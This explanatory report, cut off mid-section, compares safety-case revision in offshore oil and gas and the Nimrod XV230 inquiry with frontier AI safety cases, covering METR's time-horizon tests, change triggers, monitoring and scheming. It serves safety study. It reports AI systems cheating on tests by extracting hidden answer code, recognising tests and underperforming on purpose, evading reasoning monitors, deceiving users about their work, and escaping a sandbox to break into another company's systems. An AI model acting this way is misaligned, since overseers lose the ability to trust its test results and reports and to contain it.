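*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the regulator to accept any "material change" (a significant revision) to the safety case of a British oil or gas installation before it takes effect, even if the regulator has already accepted the original. The installation's owner or operator must send a marked-up version at least three months beforehand, unless the regulator allows less time. The current version of the regulations, which dates from 6 April 2026, also covers carbon storage and offshore hydrogen production.

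The rule on revisions gives only a few examples of what counts as a material change. Moving a production installation to a new location is material, as is converting it to a non-production installation, but drilling or altering a well is not. The industry body OEUK's *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* is meant to help companies judge the remaining cases. As at nuclear sites, the company makes the first judgement about how significant its change is.

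The duty holder must also review the safety case thoroughly at least every five years, and send the regulator a summary of the results within 28 days of finishing. The regulator can order an earlier review or demand specific revisions. If it doesn't accept the resulting revisions, it may suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating.

The regulations also cover installations that work together, such as a drilling rig beside a production platform. Each has its own accepted safety case, but an activity on one could increase the risk to people on the other. The duty holders must notify the regulator at least 21 days before the joint operation starts, and must not go ahead if the regulator objects. If the operation requires a material revision to one of the safety cases, the notice period for that revision is six weeks instead of three months. The shorter period suits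 work that may last only a few weeks, but it gives the regulator less time to examine a combination that neither safety case may cover.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the accident to design decisions made over two decades.

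Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which identifies three design flaws. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct that carried hot air between the engines. SPE, an engineering society, explains that this allowed the crew to shut down engines and restart them in flight. The duct ran through a bay beside a fuel tank, close to fuel pipes. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an equipment cooling unit that drew air from the same duct. In about 1989, the company fitted permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling.

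The duct was less dangerous at first because, as BBC News reported, the crew used the hot-air system only to start engines. The cooling unit kept the duct hot for much longer. In-flight refuelling then added a new way for fuel to escape. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay and ignited on the duct or connected pipework.

Some invented figures show why the modifications were worse together. Suppose the duct was originally hot for 2% of flying time, and fuel reached it on one flight in 10,000. If the two were independent, they would coincide on about 0.02 × 0.0001 of flights, or two in a million. Keeping the duct hot 80% of the time makes this 40 times as likely. If refuelling also makes a fuel escape five times as likely, the two modifications together make it 200 times as likely. An engineer who assessed the refuelling equipment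 but still thought of the duct as a starting system would have underestimated the danger by a factor of 40.

Interaction is only part of the explanation, since placing a hot duct beside fuel pipes was a flaw from the start. There were also warnings. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm. The rupture of a duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call", according to the review's summary.

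By then, the Ministry of Defence was having a safety case prepared for the Nimrod. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, did the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review called the safety case the best opportunity to find the flaws.

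BAE Systems identified the fire hazard from the duct and listed it as H73, but left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, 40% were still open and 30% had no classification. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

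So the hazard had been recorded, and finding it did not require a better tracing tool. A rule against accepting a safety case with open hazards would have exposed the 40%, but it would not have stopped the ministry's team from closing H73 with the wrong classification. Preventing that required someone who understood the aircraft to question the decision, and the engineers and crews at its home base had played no part in the safety case. Most of them didn't know it existed.

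In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave also warns about GSN. The top goal in a GSN diagram is that the system is safe, so an author may look for support for that conclusion instead of reasons to doubt it. Very large diagrams can also give false comfort. He cites Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, who describes diagrams that claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and simply refer the reader to a list of hazards. In the Nimrod's case, a box containing that claim could have looked complete while the list it referred to contained H73. A GSN diagram could also have exposed the problem if it had given each serious hazard its own goal and evidence.

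Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed forces write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The ministry also set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. The ministry's procurement arm, Defence Equipment & Support, lists this among the review's most significant outcomes.

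Writing the case in-house addresses the lack of practical knowledge, but it may not address the assumption, which the review found among those involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who have flown and repaired an aircraft for much of that time may be especially inclined to believe this. Kelly advises having one person who can build the argument and another who can attack it, and this applies whoever employs them.

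## Revised tests and changed models in frontier AI safety cases

Developers of frontier AI have to revise their safety cases far more often than reactor owners do, because they release new systems every few months and the tests go out of date almost as quickly. AI companies call their products models, but in a safety case the AI corresponds to the reactor and the test to the analysis model, so it is clearer to call the AI "the system".

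Suppose a developer claims, based on test results, that a system cannot yet do AI research by itself, and so cannot start a cycle in which each system quickly builds a better one. If the test or the system later changes, someone has to decide whether the results still support the claim.

### The parts of an AI test

The research nonprofit METR publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the system should succeed half the time. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that the horizon is how long a system can work unattended. The test has five parts, and changing any of them can change the result.

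The first is the task set, about 230 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and records their times, but has to estimate the times for many of the longest tasks.

Elicitation covers the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a system's full ability. It can affect results as much as the rules for dividing a reactor into cells. When METR tested OpenAI's coding system GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its usual software for running such systems, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software on a roughly comparable set of tasks.

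The scoring rule defines what counts as a success. A program marks most attempts as pass or fail, and people then check suspicious ones for cheating.

Next, a statistical model turns the marks into a horizon. If t is the human time for a task, METR estimates the system's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. For example, if h is 5 hours and β is 0.6, the system succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about half an hour.

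The last part, the threshold, corresponds to the acceptance limit. In its 2025 assessment, METR judged a horizon below 20 hours too short for a system to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to keep itself running outside human control. This gives a horizon that METR considered safe but not the one at which the danger begins, so nobody can calculate a margin as they can for a reactor.

### Who approves the tests

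No regulator approves these tests in advance the way the NRC approves an evaluation model. Developers run their own tests and may invite outsiders to run more. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outside testers still depend on company policies for access, while requirements for independent audits are slowly emerging in state laws, in agreements with the White House, and in Congress.

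METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published account. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

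METR also decides by itself when to revise the time horizon and how to describe the effect. It publishes its code, much of its data and a log of corrections, so outsiders can check a lot of the work. But after a correction, no one has to find the safety decisions that relied on the old figure and report whether they still hold, as someone would have to at a nuclear plant.

### A new task set

In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the time horizon. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and altered 53 tasks. The number of tasks that take a human at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. It also moved the tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

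The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, or by 11%. METR had also run the old tasks on the new platform, which gave 270 minutes. The change of platform therefore lowered the horizon by 19 minutes, and the new tasks raised it by 50. Under a rule like the NRC's for loss-of-coolant errors, which adds up the sizes of changes regardless of direction, the revision would count as 69 minutes, or 24% of the original figure.

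Some of those 69 minutes are probably noise, because a system's performance varies between runs. With the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes on the old platform and 78 on the new one, but with the new tasks it scored 116 and 119. If the platform had a fixed effect, the gap between platforms would have been about the same for both sets of tasks. A sum of magnitudes counts random variation as a fault in the method, so a rule of this kind for AI tests would need repeated runs to separate the two.

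Under the other US test, a revision needs no approval if the new result is "conservative or essentially the same". In a test for a dangerous ability, the longer horizon is the conservative result because it puts the system closer to the danger. The increase for Opus 4.5 would therefore need no approval, and neither would the 55% increase for OpenAI's GPT-5, although a revision that large suggests the earlier figure was quite uncertain.

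METR's time-horizon estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which is non-conservative for that system. Few people worry about GPT-4 now, but METR still uses its score to help measure how fast time horizons grow. Because estimates fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, the trend since 2023 became steeper, and the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The lower estimate for GPT-4 thus helped raise the forecast for later systems.

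The forecast matters because a developer may want to know whether the next system will be safe to build. Over 182 days, a horizon of 289 minutes would grow to about 10.3 hours at the old doubling time, while a horizon of 320 minutes would grow to about 14.0 hours at the new one. The 11% increase in the score and the shorter doubling time together raise the forecast by 35%. If someone measured the trend from 2019, using old scores for the earliest systems, the doubling time would stay at 196 days. Reviewers would need to know which of these outputs the safety case uses before calling the two versions essentially the same.

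METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating in exchange for a better test. That makes the revision more like a change of method than a change of one element. A proper comparison requires running both versions of the test on the same systems, but METR re-estimated only 14 of 33, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. A reactor owner attempting such a comparison may instead find that the old analysis program no longer runs.

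METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that systems could already do nearly everything in the new suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next large revision in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, systems designed new AI tests for METR staff to judge, and the staff considered none of them useful. A system can therefore have a long horizon on tasks that a program can grade and still lack the judgement that research requires. Using the earlier score as evidence about AI research as a whole would have stretched its intended application.

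### An error in the curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. METR (2026) explained later that month that the program should have chosen the values of h and β that best fitted the results. But it had also been subtracting a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The old program overstated the abilities of strong systems and understated those of weak ones. A flatter curve still has to match the results in the middle of the task range, so it pivots there. A strong system's success rate falls to 50% among the longest tasks, and a flatter curve puts that point at a greater task length. For a weak system, the 50% point comes before the middle of the range, and a flatter curve moves it to a shorter length. Checking the program only on systems of medium strength would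 have shown little error.

METR says the upper end of the range applies to recent systems, so suppose the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%. The horizon would have gone from 289 minutes to 320 and then to 256, a net change of −33 minutes, about the same size as January's increase. The magnitudes of the individual changes would total 19 + 50 + 64 = 133 minutes, or 46% of the original figure. The sum is more informative than the net change here because it reflects repeated changes, unrelated to the system, in a number people were quoting to the minute.

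Under the direction test, the correction is non-conservative because it makes systems look less capable. It would need approval unless the two results were essentially the same, which depends on what counts as the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If any result inside that interval counted as the same, the test would reject almost nothing.

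But most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and METR made the correction using the same attempts at the same tasks. The choice of tasks therefore can't explain the 20% difference between the two fits, which is a real shift.

Correcting a known mistake should still not require permission. It would be better to handle errors as the NRC does, by correcting the figure, estimating the effect on each system and reporting it. METR did this voluntarily and published a full explanation within 17 days.

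The direction test is more useful for optional changes to the analysis, and METR's explanation describes many of these. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which a system might have seen during training, reduces this to 7 hours 11 minutes. Capping task lengths at 8 hours lowers recent systems' horizons by 10 to 15%, and allowing for errors in the estimated human times might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. Using one value of β for every system also lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate, and this version of the analysis best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

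Each choice is reasonable, and a developer who wanted to stay below a threshold could pick the one that gave the lowest score. Requiring outside review of any optional change that lowers the score would remove much of that freedom. It would delay some real improvements, perhaps including the single value of β, but the developer could report both scores during the review.

The statistical model can also lower a system's estimated horizon when its results improve, a weakness that neither US rule would reveal. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and without them it could drop more steeply. An engineer would want to understand this behaviour before using the statistical model near a limit.

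### When the system cheats

The third case concerns the scoring rule. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public system METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

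All three scores describe the same system on the same tasks, and the standard rule gives the least conservative one. The rule is defensible because a system that reads the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But finding and exploiting a hidden weakness takes a different ability, which may be more relevant to whether people can control the system. Whether such an attempt counts as a success depends on the claim the developer wants to support.

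The same rule had mattered little seven months earlier. Counting cheating as success would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, and METR found that this would not have changed its conclusions. The rule stayed the same, but the systems changed until this minor convention determined the result, just as a change to a plant can take it outside the range in which a formula works.

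| Revision or choice | Before | After | Change | Under the direction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks and platform, Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | Conservative |
| New tasks and platform, GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | Conservative |
| New tasks and platform, a 2023 version of GPT-4 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | Non-conservative |
| Corrected curve, recent systems | Varies | Varies | Up to −20% | Non-conservative |
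| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success, then as failure | Over 270 h | 11.3 h | At least −96% | Non-conservative |

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, neither of which suggested a system far beyond its rivals. This judgement is reasonable, but it means the time horizon was no longer serving as an analysis model.

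### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A developer may retrain a system, give it new tools or let it reason for longer. Law and company policy both specify when such changes call for a new assessment, though neither sets a numerical threshold like 50 °F.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a report on each system that could pose a large-scale risk. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the argument that the risks are acceptable. Such grounds include a material change in the system's abilities or use, a serious incident, and developments that cast doubt on the tests. If the developer changes the system deliberately, the update must come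 before the release. For its most capable systems on the market, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier system or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial. The developers write these criteria themselves, and nobody has to approve them.

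The companies' own frameworks use similar language. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around periodic risk reports, which it supplements when it releases a significantly more capable system. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR was still applying in June 2026, covers any release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for a further assessment if a later version of a system has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better.

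| Text | Main trigger for a new assessment or report | Who first decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The argument for acceptable risk is materially undermined | Developer, though the AI Office can question it |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified system | Developer, under its own published criteria |
| Anthropic | Fixed reporting cycle, or a significantly more capable system | Developer |
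| OpenAI | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold without suitable safeguards | Developer |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | Developer |

Earlier frameworks set numerical triggers for testing. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements in training and elicitation. Under its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute or every three months of further training. Such triggers are easy to audit, but they can miss a small change in training that adds a dangerous ability with little extra computing. The newer wording covers that case, but it lets the developer decide what is "material" after seeing the results. A framework could use both,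 with a fixed number as a minimum and the broader wording for anything it misses.

The lack of a number matters most near a threshold. Anthropic plans extra security and monitoring for when AI speeds up its research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, it reported that it didn't believe its systems had reached this point, and it invited METR to examine the claim, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones). After 11 weeks at the company, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

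thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how the estimates rose. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, the documentation for one of its Haiku systems gave about 1.7, and adding newer internal systems raised that to about 1.9. The last step added only 0.2, but it used up two-thirds of the distance between 1.7 and 2. It also came from a decision about which systems to include, which is part of the analysis.

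Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold then depends on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. If progress has doubled, the total acceleration meets the threshold, but AI by itself has made progress only about 1.8 times as fast, which falls just short. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not describe herself as part of the investigation, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report as proprietary, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

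### Relying on an earlier system's assessment

A full assessment takes time, so developers would like to reuse the last one when a new system differs only slightly. The EU Code allows this for a system that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference system. For each risk, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur. The new system must also score no higher than the reference on suitable light-weight tests, apart from negligible differences. Finally, the developer must know of nothing else about the new system that would increase the risk. A system that qualifies doesn't need an independent outside evaluation for that risk.

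The score condition resembles "essentially the same", but a lower score has the opposite effect. Under the Code, a lower score for a new system on the same test supports reuse because it suggests the system is less dangerous, whereas under section 50.59's criterion on methods, a lower score from a new method for the same plant needs review because it suggests the method is more lenient. If the developer changes the test and the system together, a lower score could mean a less dangerous system or a more lenient test. To tell which, someone has to run the old test on the new system or the new test on the old system.

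The Code also limits drift by normally requiring the reference to have been through the full process. Without this condition, a developer could compare each system only with its predecessor. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 18% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. Ten increases of that size would produce a horizon of about 12 hours, although each system would look much like the one before.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how to rely carefully on an earlier assessment. METR had concluded that modest development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to create either of the two dangers it was assessing. It therefore asked whether the new system was a "low-risk incremental improvement", with no risky changes to its design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. It compared the new system's score with GPT-5's, the historical trend and a pessimistic forecast. The forecast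 gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still below 20 hours.

This reliance had two weaknesses. Several conditions rested on assurances from OpenAI, for example that the company had not suppressed any relevant abilities or trained the system to hide misaligned reasoning. METR stated that it had not verified these assurances independently. It also could not rule out a breakthrough that would disrupt the trend.

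But METR limited its conclusion to six months. NRC approvals of methods normally have no expiry date, because the physical behavior they model, such as that of steam, doesn't change. An expiry date is a simple protection when the system under test keeps changing, because the conclusion lapses even if nobody notices that a condition has failed. By June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol started at 11.3 hours and had no reliable upper limit, so extending the earlier conclusion without a new assessment would have been hard to justify.

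OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, shows why similar scores may not be enough. OpenAI found that the model performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that scores at one level of the card's biological tests fell slightly. Sequitur Research, an outside company, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses.

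Sequitur's result and the signs that the new system recognized tests are reasons not to conclude from its slightly lower scores alone that it is similarly safe for biological risk. OpenAI did not use the comparison to draw that conclusion. It classed the system as High risk in biology and strengthened its safeguards, so the doubtful scores mattered less. The example still counts against using a few lightweight tests to decide whether outsiders should examine a system, because here outsiders supplied the evidence that the scores might be misleading.

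### Dynamic safety cases

Cârlan and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They observed that in most industries engineers write the safety case before the system is used and revise it by hand, which would be too slow and expensive for AI. Their management system keeps the argument in a form a program can check and links its claims to measurements called safety performance indicators. They took both ideas from work on self-driving vehicles.

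Each indicator has a threshold. Suppose a developer claims that a system can't help an unskilled person attack a company's network, and supports this with a score below 20% on a set of cyber tasks. If a new version scores 26%, the program flags the claim and everything above it in the argument. It could also monitor for real incidents or newly published methods for getting better performance from the system. People then decide whether to repair the argument, add safeguards or withdraw the system.

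Indicators catch problems that version checks miss. In the invented plant with the corrected steam-break analysis, an indicator on the sensor claim would immediately show that the new temperature exceeded the sensors' tested limit. But someone must choose the indicator and its threshold, and indicators won't reveal a dependency that nobody recorded. Cârlan and colleagues, who tried the approach on a template for cyber risks, stressed that the initial argument must be correct, especially for the most severe risks.

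Developers have since adopted some of the measurements without the connected argument. Anthropic publishes risk reports and has said it will give six METR staff access to its premises and researchers similar to that of its employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents complete real research tasks, and OpenAI wants the law to require all AI developers to publish such indicators. The agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These figures are useful, but they don't come with a threshold at which a particular safety claim fails, so a reader can't tell what OpenAI would have to do if the rate reached 60%.

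### Where an AI test stops being valid

The main objection to treating AI tests like reactor calculations is that nobody knows the range over which the tests are valid. Reactor codes use physical laws and fitted formulas whose ranges have been tested. METR's curve is fitted to about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and has no physical laws behind it. A task may also be hard for an AI system for reasons unrelated to how long it takes a human.

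Testers can state limits as they find them. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, which is the kind of restriction the NRC would attach to an approved method. Approved reactor codes have had gaps too, since some left out the fact that fuel conducts heat less well as it is used. But two tasks of equal length can be very different tests, and a limit on length doesn't account for that. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished systems.

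Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks badly overstate what systems can do in real research. OpenAI's figures give this some support. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October implies a 50% horizon far below the 11.3 hours that METR's strictest scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June, although the tasks and methods differ. Overstatement is conservative when the claim is that a system is too weak to be dangerous. METR argued this way in 2025, treating its scores as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. The same error would be non-conservative if the developer relied on the system's ability, for example to spot another system's misbehaviour.

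The upper bound may not hold if a system recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which a reactor cannot do in an experiment. Suppose an old system can do half of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises the test in 20% of attempts and deliberately fails those. It scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. A new system can do 70% of the tasks, but recognises the test in half of its attempts and deliberately fails those too, so it scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. The new system is more dangerous, but its lower score would meet the score condition for "similarly safe or safer".

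Testers can look for this by reading the system's reasoning. METR found no evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was deliberately underperforming, but called its own evidence weak. It saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and found the openness of that system's misbehavior somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported the problems. METR added that it might worry more about a later system that showed less misbehavior, because that system could have learned to hide it. This inference is sensible, but it means that no result would fully reassure a developer. Reading the reasoning will also help less if later systems get better at evading monitors, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in some tests.

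The more robust reply is to give successes more weight than failures. A system that completes a dangerous task without cheating has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test, but one that fails may lack the ability or may not have tried. A developer can therefore carry over a finding that an earlier system was dangerous, and apply the same safeguards to its successor, with little new testing. Carrying over a finding that the earlier system was harmless requires new support, including evidence that the successor recognises tests no more often. Under the EU Code, doubt about whether test results hold outside the test is a ground for updating a report, so a marked rise in test recognition should trigger an update even if every score stays the same.

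## Combining separate lines of evidence in frontier AI safety cases

When test scores can no longer show that an AI system is too weak to be dangerous, its developer needs other evidence that it is safe. This may be evidence that safeguards would stop the system from doing harm, or that the system isn't inclined to do any. Different teams often produce this evidence, sometimes using different versions of the system. Combining their results in one safety case raises the same problem as combining two approved reactor codes.

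### Inability, safeguards and disposition

An inability argument claims that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues base their sketch of an early AI safety case on this kind of argument. They set red lines, which are dangerous abilities the system must not have, and cite evidence that it lacks them. In 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) thought such evidence was enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities.

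For some risks, that is no longer true. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra system might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A claim that Astra was too weak to do serious damage would have been hard to support.

A safeguard argument is that the system could do harm but a safeguard would prevent it. The safeguard might be a filter on requests, a sandbox (a closed computing environment that limits what the system can reach) or a monitor that watches the system's actions.

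A disposition argument claims that the system would not try to do harm. Good behaviour in tests is weak support for this, because a scheming system, meaning one that hides its real aims, would behave well whenever it expected people to be watching. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* defines scheming broadly enough to include scheming that first develops after training, while people are using the system. A disposition result obtained before release may therefore no longer hold after it.

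Even an honest test can miss a rare fault. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a problem may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Suppose a system turns hostile once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing this. If the public holds 10 million conversations a day, the fault appears about 100 times a day.

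Disposition can also get worse from one version to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go beyond its task without asking, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI still hoped to train later systems from the same base model, which suggests that evidence on disposition has to be gathered again after each round of training.

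*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, lists 16 arguments that a developer could use and rates each on practicality, the most confidence it could give, and how well it would work with very powerful systems. None gets full marks on all three. Monitoring, testbeds and externalised reasoning, in which the system writes out its reasoning where others can read it, are among the highest rated. A monitor may depend on reading that reasoning, so the arguments from monitoring and externalised reasoning can fail for the same reason.

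### A template for cyber attacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, shows how separately produced results can support one inability claim. The developer starts with risk models, which describe how someone could use the system to cause harm through a cyber attack. The developer uses these models to derive proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of an attack and are safe to test. The developer then defines the settings for running the tasks and links the results to the main claim through a series of narrower claims.

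The template shows assumptions that a table of scores would hide. If a system fails every proxy task, that supports the main claim only if the risk models cover the serious kinds of attack, a system that fails the tasks would also fail at a real attack, and the testers got the system to perform at its full ability. One group might write the risk models, another build the tasks and a third run them. Each group could do good work without anyone checking that the tasks still matched the risk models.

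Goemans and colleagues presented the template as a proof of concept. Later researchers have tried it with automatic indicators and with methods for judging confidence, but the AI systems have changed more than the template. Once a system can do some of the proxy tasks, the developer has to claim that it cannot do them with the safeguards on. The risk models and tasks remain useful, but the case now depends on a second set of tests, which must match the first.

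### A safeguard tested with another system

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of system A's harmful actions in a test, and the developer then uses the monitor on system B. The 99% figure is specific to the combination of the monitor and A, just as a reactor's heat-flux limit is specific to a pairing of code and correlation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a system's reasoning and actions. A system that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If B writes down less than A, the same monitor will catch less.

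B may also attempt more harmful actions than A. If A would attempt 10 a year, a monitor that misses 1% of them lets through one every 10 years on average. If B would attempt 1,000 a year, the same monitor lets through 10 a year on average. Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough therefore depends partly on B's disposition.

The developer can repeat the test with B, but a short repeat is weak evidence that the miss rate is low. If the monitor misses nothing in n independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. This upper bound is about 10% after 30 trials and 1% after 300.

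OpenAI has tested its new monitoring on recorded behaviour from July 2026, when its agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened, the recorded agents could not react to the monitoring, and a later system could leave different traces.

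OpenAI's guidelines for training handle this link between lines of evidence better for containment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend attacking the sandbox with saved versions of the system from the training run itself, so that the test uses a system close to the one the sandbox must contain.

### Tests run with unequal effort

Developers often test a system's dangerous abilities with its safeguards off, using the best prompting and tools they have. A separate team may test the safeguards with less time or simpler tools. The invented results below show how a safety case can go wrong by combining the results of these two tests.

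| Share of dangerous tasks completed | Strong elicitation | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 60% | 5% |
| Safeguards on | Not tested | 1% |

Under weak elicitation, the safeguards reduced the share of tasks the system could complete by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%. If they did equally well under strong elicitation, the share would fall from 60% to 12%. The true figure could be higher than 12%, because safeguards that work against casual users may work less well against skilled ones. A reader who sees only the 60% and the 1% may wrongly conclude that the safeguards stop almost everything.

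The weaker test may describe ordinary use quite well, because most users put in little effort. But a safety case about catastrophic misuse mostly concerns the few people with the most skill and patience, and for them the developer needs the result missing from the table. If a full test is too expensive, the developer could run a sample of the tasks under strong elicitation with the safeguards on, and report the wider uncertainty.

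### How much a second layer adds

OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

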